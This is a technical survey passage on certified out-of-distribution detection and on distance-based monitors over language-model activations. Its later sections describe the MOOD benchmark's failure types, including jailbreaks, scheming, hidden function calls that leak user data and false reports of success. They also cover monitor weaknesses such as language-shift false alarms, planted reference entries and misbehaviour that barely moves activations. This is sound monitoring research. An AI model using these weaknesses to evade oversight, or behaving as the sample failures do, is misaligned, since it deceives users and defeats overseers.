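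An earlier method, Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU), guarantees low confidence within a certain Mahalanobis distance of an input, measured between pixels rather than features. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) converted this guarantee to a per-pixel budget. A change of $r$ to each of $n$ pixel values has a Euclidean length of $r\sqrt n$, and therefore a Mahalanobis length of up to $r\sqrt{n/\lambda_{\min}}$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix used in the distance. (The paper's formula uses the largest eigenvalue, but its definition of the distance leads to one over the smallest.) The converted guarantee was useless because, even for random noise, the upper limit on the confidence was above the highest confidence on any in-distribution test image.

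### Following intervals through the network

The constant $L$ has to hold for all inputs. Interval bound propagation instead computes a bound for one input and the inputs near it, by tracking the range of values each activation in the network can take.

At the input, each pixel value lies between $x_j-\varepsilon$ and $x_j+\varepsilon$. For the largest possible output of a linear layer, the method combines the upper ends of the inputs that have positive weights with the lower ends of those that have negative weights. Let $W^+$ and $W^-$ be the positive and negative parts of the weight matrix, $b$ the constant term, and $\underline z$ and $\overline z$ the lower and upper ends from the previous layer. With the ReLU activation $\sigma$, the new upper end is

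$$\overline z_{\text{new}}=\sigma\big(W^+\overline z+W^-\underline z+b\big)$$

The lower end follows by swapping $\overline z$ and $\underline z$.

Suppose two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, have the values 0.5 and 0.4, and each can change by up to 0.1 in either direction. One neuron computes $a=2x_1-x_2$, which lies between 0.3 and 0.9. Another computes $b=x_1+x_2$, which lies between 0.7 and 1.1. If the next layer computes $a-b$, the method gives an upper bound of $0.9-0.7=0.2$. But $a-b$ equals $x_1-2x_2$, which can't exceed 0. The bound is valid but loose, because it combines the highest $a$, which needs $x_1=0.6$, with the lowest $b$, which needs $x_1=0.4$. Each further layer can add to this error.

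Bitterwolf and colleagues use these intervals in a training method called GOOD (Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection). It bounds the difference between every pair of logits and converts these bounds into an upper limit on the top softmax probability. For example, if there are ten classes and no logit can exceed another by more than 1, the top probability is at most $1/(1+9e^{-1})\approx23\%$. Training lowers this limit around outlier images while the network learns to classify ordinary images as usual.

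The result is a guaranteed AUROC, a lower bound on the AUROC when an attacker perturbs every OOD image as damagingly as the budget allows. The in-distribution images stay unaltered. The strongest attack found gives an upper bound on the same quantity, so the true worst case lies between the two:

| Training set | Budget per pixel value | OOD set | No attack | Strongest attack found | Guaranteed |
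|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.3 | Letters | 99.0% | 53.8% | 3.3% |
| House numbers | 0.03 | CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | CIFAR-100 | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |

On the house-number images, no attack within a budget of 0.03, or nearly eight brightness levels, can bring the AUROC below 98.1%. On CIFAR-10, the worst-case AUROC is provably below chance, even though the budget is only two and a half brightness levels.

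The CIFAR-10 row comes from a version that enforces the guarantee on only the easiest 80% of outliers in each batch. The outliers came from a pool of 50 million web images, some of which still showed objects from CIFAR-10 classes. Forcing low confidence around those images also lowers confidence on real CIFAR-10 images. Enforcing the guarantee on every outlier raised the guaranteed AUROC to 54.2% but cut the AUROC without an attack to 70.0%.

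GOOD loses little accuracy compared with ordinary training of the same network. On CIFAR-10, both reached 90.1%. Certifying the class labels themselves lowers accuracy far more, and interval training for that purpose reached only 71.2% with a budget of 2/255. But its loose intervals restrict GOOD to shallow networks, while an ordinary residual network reaches 95% on CIFAR-10. Meinke and colleagues tried to train GOOD on CIFAR-100 and never exceeded 25% accuracy.

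### A separate network for the guarantee

Meinke and colleagues therefore moved the guarantee into a second, small network. Their method, ProoD, trains a five-layer discriminator to estimate the probability $q(x)$ that an input is in-distribution, and uses interval bounds to keep $q$ low around outliers. A classifier of any architecture supplies its own class probabilities $p_k(x)$. The combined probability of class $k$ out of $K$ is

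$$q(x)\,p_k(x)+\frac{1-q(x)}{K}$$

If the discriminator rejects the input, all classes get nearly the same probability. Since no $p_k$ can exceed 1, an upper bound $\bar q$ on the discriminator's output limits the top probability to $\bar q+(1-\bar q)/K$. With ten classes and $\bar q=0.2$, the top probability is at most 28%, even if the attacker has made the classifier completely certain.

Mixing in the same amount for every class doesn't change which class ranks first, so the discriminator never alters a prediction. An engineer can add a discriminator to a finished classifier, although the guarantees are slightly better if the classifier is trained with the discriminator in place. ProoD also requires the weights in the discriminator's last layer to be negative. Under a mild condition, this makes the confidence fall towards $1/K$ as an input is scaled up, the reverse of what Hein and colleagues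 proved for ordinary ReLU networks.

These are the AUROC values for a budget of 0.01, with the accuracy of an ordinarily trained classifier in brackets:

| Training set | Accuracy | OOD set | No attack | Strongest attack found | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.0% (95.0%) | CIFAR-100 | 89.8% | 46.8% | 46.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.0% (95.0%) | House numbers | 98.3% | 54.1% | 53.3% |
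| CIFAR-100 | 77.2% (77.4%) | CIFAR-10 | 76.6% | 17.4% | 17.3% |
| Nine animal groups from ImageNet | 97.3% (96.3%) | Flowers | 96.9% | 58.0% | 57.5% |

The attacked and guaranteed values are very close, so a tighter proof could hardly improve the guarantee for these networks. A larger discriminator didn't help either. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the guaranteed value was still 39.2% for perturbations of up to 8/255, three times the limit used in training.

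At a threshold suited to practical use, however, the guarantee is almost useless. When the detector accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images, it misses 9.1% of house-number images without an attack. Under attack, the guaranteed upper limit on the miss rate is 100%, and the attacks reached that limit. Results on the other OOD sets were much the same, and Meinke and colleagues write that no method at the time could give a useful guarantee for the miss rate.

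This is compatible with a guaranteed AUROC of 53%, because the confidence threshold must be low enough to accept nearly all CIFAR-10 images, not just typical ones. The discriminator alone does slightly better at such a threshold, with a guaranteed miss rate of 84.9% on house numbers, but it misses 76.9% of them even without an attack.

GOOD and ProoD certify softmax confidence, not distances between features. Their guarantees cover only OOD inputs, so they do not rule out attacks that cause in-distribution inputs to be flagged as OOD. Interval bounds could in principle also certify a distance score. The bounds define a box containing every feature vector the attack can produce, and the shortest distance from that box to a stored vector is a lower bound on the attacked input's distance to that vector. Neither paper tests this. For a deep pretrained encoder, the box would probably be wide enough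 to contain training features, which would reduce the lower bound to zero.

### Averaging the score over noise

Randomized smoothing gives a certificate without any analysis of the network. It replaces a score $s$ with its average over Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added to the input:

$$\bar s(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[s(x+\eta)\big],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

The noisy copies of $x$ and of an attacked input $x+\delta$ form two clouds. If $\delta$ is short compared with $\sigma$, the clouds overlap almost completely, so the average of $s$ can't differ much between them, however sharply $s$ varies.

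*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) shows that, for a score between 0 and 1, the average changes by at most $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,/\sigma\approx0.8/\sigma$ times the length of the change to the input. This constant can be halved, because subtracting 0.5 from the score leaves all differences unchanged but reduces its largest absolute value from 1 to 0.5.

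The method also suits distance scores, although Franco and colleagues apply it to class probabilities. A nearest-neighbour distance between unit-length features is at most 2, so dividing it by 2 puts it in the required range. The earlier example with $d=1.8$ and $t=1.0$ becomes an average score of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.5. With $\sigma=0.25$ and the halved constant, the certified radius is

$$\frac{(0.9-0.5)\times0.25}{0.4}=0.25$$

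This is slightly more than the 0.2 from the encoder with $L=4$, and it holds for any encoder. The Mahalanobis distance has no upper limit, so an engineer would first have to cap it at some value above the threshold.

The certificate applies only to the smoothed score, which needs its own threshold. This score is an average that cannot be computed exactly, so it is estimated from many noisy copies of the input, and the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty. The noise also makes detection worse, as Stoica and colleagues found with ROSS.

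Franco and colleagues state their theorem for the top class probability. If its average $p$ exceeds 1/2, then for every change shorter than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard Gaussian distribution function, the top probability stays below

$$p+\sqrt{2/\pi}\;\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

For $p=60\%$, the limit is 80%, but for $p=70\%$ it is above 100% and so provides no guarantee. The theorem is poorly suited to OOD detection because a well-behaved network gives most OOD inputs a top probability below 1/2. The limit on the rate of change applies even when the top probability is below 1/2, so it can certify those inputs directly.

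Diffusion-denoised smoothing reduces the damage from noise by cleaning up the image before scoring. It adds the noise, then runs a pretrained diffusion model for a single step to remove it. The certificate still holds because the denoiser is part of the score being averaged. *Beyond Classification* (2025) feeds the denoised images to a pretrained vision encoder and passes the features to a separate head for each task. A distance detector could replace that head.

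Franco and colleagues built a detector, DISTRO, from a diffusion denoiser, an existing OOD detector and a certified discriminator like ProoD's. They report that the average of all their OOD detection metrics rose by about 13% on CIFAR-10 and 5% on CIFAR-100 compared with earlier methods. An average over such different metrics doesn't show how much the guarantees improved. The denoiser can make attacks fail in a test, but this doesn't prove that the detector is robust, because a certificate requires averaging over many noisy copies of the input.

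ROSS, which Stoica and colleagues published in May 2026, has been tested against attacks, but the paper proves no limit on what other attacks could do. With its best base score on CIFAR-10 and a threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images, ROSS accepted 51% of attacked OOD images at a budget of 2/255 and 82% at 8/255. Query-based attacks without gradients did not reliably defeat it within 8/255.

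A median over noisy copies can have its own certificate, which researchers first developed for object detection. If an attack changes the input by a length $r$, the median can rise no higher than the score at percentile $\Phi(r/\sigma)$ of the original noisy scores and fall no lower than the score at percentile $\Phi(-r/\sigma)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. ROSS uses $\sigma = 0.1$, and changing every value of a CIFAR image by 8/255 gives a length of 1.74, more than 17 standard deviations. The matching upper percentile is too close to 100% to estimate with any realistic number of copies. With ROSS's 25 copies, the median alone could be certified with 95% confidence only up to a length of about 0.12, roughly half a brightness level per pixel value.

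### What a robust detector implies about classifiers

Flagging an attacked input looks easier than classifying it correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that the advantage is limited. The paper considers classifiers that can also reject an input. Such a system is robust on an image $x$ at distance $\varepsilon$ if it classifies $x$ correctly and, for every perturbed version within $\varepsilon$, either rejects it or gives the right label. From any such system, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects and is robust at $\varepsilon/2$:

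1. Run the original system on the possibly attacked input $\hat x$. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects $\hat x$, search all inputs within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that it accepts, and output the label of that input.
3. If there is none, output a random label.

Suppose $x$ is a picture of a cat and $\hat x$ is a copy altered by at most $\varepsilon/2$. The search in step 2 always succeeds, because $x$ is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and the system accepts $x$. The search might find a different picture first, but that picture is also within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and therefore within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. The system is robust at that distance, so any picture it accepts there gets the label "cat". By the same principle, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

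The classifier is impractical because nobody knows how to search every input around an image efficiently when the system is a neural network. But the construction needs no extra training data, and the evidence Tramèr reviews suggests that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. A classifier more robust than any built so far would therefore be surprising even if it were impractical.

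This gives a quick check on published claims. Tramèr compared the claims made for 14 detectors of adversarial examples at distance $\varepsilon$ with the best classifier then known at $\varepsilon/2$. In 12 cases, the claim implied a classifier far better than any that existed. The results that Lee and colleagues reported for their Mahalanobis detector imply a robust accuracy of at least 81% on CIFAR-10 at 10/255, while the best classifier reached 59%.

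Such a mismatch probably means that the tests were too weak, though the detector might be a real breakthrough. Tramèr had to treat results against a few fixed attacks as if they covered every attack, and most of the papers included no adaptive attacks. Later attacks broke several of these detectors completely.

Certified results can't be overstated in this way, and they are consistent with the theorem. One certified classifier reached 39% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 4/255, and a certified system with a reject option reached 37% at 8/255. Rejection seems to allow about twice the budget for similar accuracy.

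Tramèr's theorem does not transfer directly to OOD detection. Its definition covers only attacks that start from an in-distribution image with a correct label. A mailbox given to a traffic-sign classifier has no correct label, and the detector should reject every image within $\varepsilon$ of it. A system could meet the definition and still accept every mailbox. Conversely, ProoD limits the confidence around OOD images but is not designed to protect the labels of in-distribution ones. A strong result in detecting attacked mailboxes therefore doesn't imply a breakthrough in classifying attacked stop signs.

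The check does apply when the same detector is also meant to catch attacked in-distribution images, as Lee and colleagues intended. For example, a claim that a stop sign altered by up to 8/255 is always either read correctly or flagged implies that a traffic-sign classifier robust at 4/255 exists. The claim has to include error rates at a threshold, because an AUROC alone can't be converted into a robust accuracy. The check therefore can't be applied to many published results on robust OOD detection.

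One can also apply the theorem with "in-distribution" and "OOD" as the two classes. A detector that is robust for both groups at $\varepsilon$ is then a robust two-class classifier at $\varepsilon$, without the construction. If the detector can also output "unsure", the theorem applies in its original form, and this third output increases the budget by at most a factor of two. Both cases compare the detector with robust classifiers for that two-class task, which have no long-established record like the one for CIFAR-10 labels.

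### Inputs outside the guarantee

A certificate shows that a decision is stable, not that it is correct. The formula $(d-t)/L$ gives a positive radius only if the detector already flags the unaltered input. In the experiment where the features of dogs overlapped with those of cats, most of the dogs would have had a distance below any usable threshold, so they would have had no detection to certify. Lowering $L$ can't fix this. In the extreme case of feature collapse, an encoder maps every image to the same point, so it has $L=0$ and detects nothing. A conformal threshold doesn't help either, because it limits false alarms, not misses.

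Changes outside the budget are also easy to make. Brightening a whole CIFAR image by a tenth of the pixel range changes it by a Euclidean distance of 5.5. Turning a 5-by-5-pixel patch from black to white changes the image by 8.7, more than 40 times the radius of 0.2 in the first example. An attacker with a sticker or a lamp has no reason to stay within such a radius. Tramèr's theorem doesn't extend to stickers, because the usual measure of a sticker's size, the number of adjacent pixels changed, doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality.

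The proof for distance scores also assumes that the reference set stays fixed, so it gives no protection against planted entries.

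## Distance detectors on the activations of language models

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes one vector per token. A 12-layer model therefore computes 2,400 vectors for a 200-token text, whereas an image classifier computes a single feature vector just before the class scores. To measure a distance, an engineer has to pick layers and token positions and combine their vectors into one. The engineer also has to decide what counts as in-distribution, which is harder when the model was trained on much of the internet.

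### Combining the tokens

Models such as BERT and RoBERTa read the whole text at once. A special marker at the start of the text gets a vector at every layer, and the classifier uses the one from the last layer. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues, 2021) used the Mahalanobis distance on such features to recognise requests outside a dialogue system's scope. The Mahalanobis distance beat the softmax baseline, a likelihood ratio and, by a wide margin, the Euclidean distance. It also remained stable with a distilled model, a smaller network trained to imitate a larger one.

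The marker's vector serves the classification task, so fine-tuning can remove other information from it. Chen, Bi and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, instead averaged over all $n$ tokens and all $L$ layers. If $h_\ell^j$ is the vector of token $j$ at layer $\ell$, the feature vector is

$$z=\frac{1}{nL}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{j=1}^{n}h_\ell^j$$

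They fine-tuned RoBERTa on four datasets and used texts from other tasks as OOD inputs. One of the four, SST-2, consists of single sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. These are the average AUROC values:

| Score and features | SST-2 | All four training sets |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 88.1% | 91.7% |
| Mahalanobis, marker, last layer | 91.9% | 96.7% |
| Mahalanobis, all tokens, last layer | 93.1% | 97.0% |
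| Mahalanobis, marker, all layers | 93.9% | 97.4% |
| Mahalanobis, all tokens, all layers | 97.8% | 99.3% |

The second row is the method of Podolskiy and colleagues. Using the best subset of layers, chosen with access to the test data, was only 0.3 points better on SST-2 than using all of them.

### Choosing the reference set

Developers often don't disclose a language model's pretraining data, so an outsider can't check whether a text is OOD relative to that data. In practice, the reference set is a sample of normal use, such as past requests or conversations that reviewers judged safe. *SafetyNet* (Chaudhary and Barez, 2025), for example, takes normal behaviour as the baseline and treats harmful outputs as outliers. A large distance then means that an input is unlike this sample, although the model may have seen thousands of similar texts in pretraining.

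Such a sample usually has no class labels, so the simplest choice is to fit one Gaussian to all of it. *Rainproof* (2022) found that a single Gaussian fits the features of text generators badly. In translation models, the features form several clusters, so an OOD text that lands between them can get a small distance, as in the earlier example of a class with two kinds of picture.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) adapted the relative Mahalanobis distance to models that turn one text into another, as in translation. The method fits one Gaussian to the features of the training inputs and another to those of the outputs, then subtracts the distance under a background Gaussian. Because there are no classes, a background fitted to the same texts would always give a score of zero, so the background has to be fitted to other text. Measuring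 the outputs can help because they are often worse when the input is unfamiliar, and so easier to tell from good training examples. Selective generation uses these scores to withhold outputs that are likely to be poor.

### Detecting misbehaviour that nobody anticipated

More recent work uses distances to look for unusual behaviour by the model. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, built a benchmark called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution). It tests guard models, which are language models trained to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. Off-the-shelf guards have already seen most known failures, so Feng and colleagues trained their own on 85,164 conversations that exclude seven kinds:

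- jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request so that the assistant complies
- false claims about function calls, such as reporting success after an error
- hidden function calls, such as secretly emailing the user's data to someone
- insecure code
- scheming, where the assistant's written reasoning reveals a malicious plan and an effort to avoid detection
- extreme sycophancy
- controlling responses, which steer the user towards harmful actions

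The first four kinds have unfamiliar prompts. The other three pair familiar prompts with unfamiliar responses.

The Mahalanobis detector fits one Gaussian to the guard's last-layer features for safe training conversations and measures how far a new conversation is from it. Feng and colleagues add this distance to the guard's own score, weighting it as heavily as they can without reducing detection of familiar unsafe conversations. They do the same with perplexity, which measures how badly a language model trained on the safe conversations predicts a new one. The other baselines are an ensemble of five guards and a set of instruction-tuned models that rate a conversation's safety and their own certainty about it.

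These are the shares of unsafe conversations detected at a 1% false alarm rate on familiar safe ones, using Gemma 2 9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters:

| Failure | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| False claims about function calls | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden function calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
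| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling responses | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of the seven | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

The paper's averages are higher (38.8% for the guard alone and 44.8% with the Mahalanobis distance) because they include familiar unsafe conversations, and the guard already catches 91% of those.

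The Mahalanobis distance was the best single addition to a guard for five of the six base models, and perplexity was best for the smallest Gemma model. Feng and colleagues report the distance only in combination with a guard, so the results don't show how well it would work alone. The ensemble did slightly worse than one guard because its members made much the same judgements.

The gain also depends on the threshold. On the paper's own average, adding the Mahalanobis distance raised detection by 12 points at a 2% false alarm rate but by about one point at 0.5%. The paper reports the same combination's detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate as both 43.1% and 44.8%, so differences of a point or two mean little.

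Feng and colleagues emphasise that a small guard with OOD detection can match one 20 times larger. This holds for the Qwen2.5 models, where a 1.5-billion-parameter guard with both additions averaged 36.7%, compared with 36.0% for a 32-billion-parameter guard alone. It doesn't hold for Gemma, where the smallest guard with both additions averaged 34.8%, compared with 40.4% for the largest guard alone.

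Averaging over tokens, which had worked well with RoBERTa, hardly helped here. With the guard's last-layer vectors averaged over the conversation, the combination detected 31.9% of the seven failures, almost the same as the guard alone. It reached the 38.1% in the table only with the last token's vector. These models process text from left to right, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole conversation, and the guard's training acts directly on that vector. With the last token's vector from the original pretrained model, the combination detected only 32.1%.

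Training on more kinds of failure helped more than measuring distance. When the Gemma 2 9B guard also trained on six kinds of failure, it detected an average of 51.8% of the seventh. Part of this gain comes from similarities between the test sets, since two of them involve function calls. Measuring distance still worked slightly better on jailbreaks.

Labelled examples can also be used to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a particular behaviour from the activations. *Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models* trained probes for 18 signs of misalignment and reports an AUROC of 93.5% on benchmarks outside the training distribution. That figure isn't comparable with the detection rates in MOOD, but it makes probes a serious alternative for behaviour that someone can describe in advance.

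Nobody wrote the MOOD conversations to evade the monitor. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* reports that attackers have evaded even the strongest defences that inspect one query at a time. Refusal probes and OOD detectors are both defences of this kind.

### False alarms from language, topic and length

MOOD includes 500 harmless conversations machine-translated into Swahili. The guard alone flagged none of them, the guard with perplexity flagged 10.9%, and the guard with the Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4%. This last combination flagged only 1.8% of the insecure code, so it was far more sensitive to a change of language than to a dangerous change in what the assistant wrote.

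Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the reference set cut these false alarms to 7.6% without reducing detection of the seven failures. Twenty can be enough because, like an attacker's planted points, they inflate the variance in the direction they share. If $m$ of $n$ reference conversations deviate in the same way, that deviation can add at most about $n/m$ to the squared distance of a similar input. With 20 Swahili conversations among 40,000, the limit is about 2,000, however far away Swahili was before. An unsafe conversation in Swahili would also get a smaller distance, and MOOD has no such conversations to test whether the monitor would still catch it.

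Averaging token vectors can cause false alarms on short texts. Suppose that token vectors vary independently and the reference texts are all 400 tokens long. An average over 25 tokens has 16 times the variance of an average over 400, so an ordinary 25-token message would get about 16 times the usual squared distance. An ordinary 1,600-token text would get only a quarter of the usual squared distance, which makes something unusual in a long text easier to miss. The effect is weaker in real text because neighbouring tokens are related. Feng and colleagues saw a similar dilution with perplexity in the conversations with false claims about function calls, where only a few tokens were surprising and the average over the conversation hid them.

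The features can also encode length directly. Chen, Bi and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read properties of a sentence from its feature vector. Accuracy on sentence length was 48.6% with the marker's last-layer vector and 91.3% with the average over all tokens and layers. They then compared two kinds of shift:

| Training set and OOD set | What changes | Marker, last layer | All tokens, all layers |
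|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 and IMDB film reviews | length and style | 69.9% | 97.6% |
| Five news categories and the remaining ones | topic | 83.4% | 83.8% |

Averaging greatly improved detection of the first shift and barely changed detection of the second. This may not be an improvement for every purpose, because a sentiment classifier may handle full film reviews well, and many of these detections would then be false alarms.

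### Separating a change of subject from a change in behaviour

A test can credit a detector with finding misbehaviour when it has only found a new subject. Suppose these are the average distances of four groups of conversations:

| | Normal behaviour | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar subject | 50 | 52 |
| Unfamiliar subject | 90 | 92 |

Comparing normal behaviour on familiar subjects with misbehaviour on unfamiliar ones gives a difference of 42, but only 2 of that is due to behaviour. A sound test compares normal behaviour with misbehaviour within the same row.

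The Mahalanobis distance raised detection by 4 to 11 points on the three MOOD sets with familiar prompts. Token counts and reading levels overlap considerably between the test sets and the training data, so length alone is unlikely to explain the gains. But the scheming responses have a distinctive format, with written reasoning followed by an answer. Testing harmless responses in the same format would show how much of the 11-point gain on scheming comes from the plan itself rather than the format. The function-call and coding sets need similar controls, such as honest reports of a failed call and secure answers to the same coding tasks. Swahili is the only harmless unfamiliar set in the benchmark.

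"Quirky" language models allow a more controlled test. Researchers train them to answer normally when a prompt mentions Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentions Bob. The detector uses the Alice prompts as its reference set and should flag the Bob prompts. A detector could do this by recognising the name alone, so the non-profit research group EleutherAI also tested models with many names in each role. Its *mad research update* reports significantly worse detection with the varied names, which suggests that part of the earlier success came from recognising a name.

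*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tried many features and scores on such models, including the Mahalanobis distance at each layer and a score based on the local density of stored activations. Detection was good on some tasks, but no detector worked across all models and tasks.

EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* found much weaker detection with Llama 3.1 8B than with Mistral 7B, two open models of similar size. Detection depended largely on the distance between the average activations for the two kinds of prompt. Two other methods, one that models the density of the activations and one that breaks them into sparse features, did about as well as the Mahalanobis distance. On the tasks where detection was hard, Llama showed the trained errors less strongly than Mistral but still clearly made them. A model's behaviour can therefore change in ways that matter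 without moving its activations far enough for these detectors to flag the change reliably.
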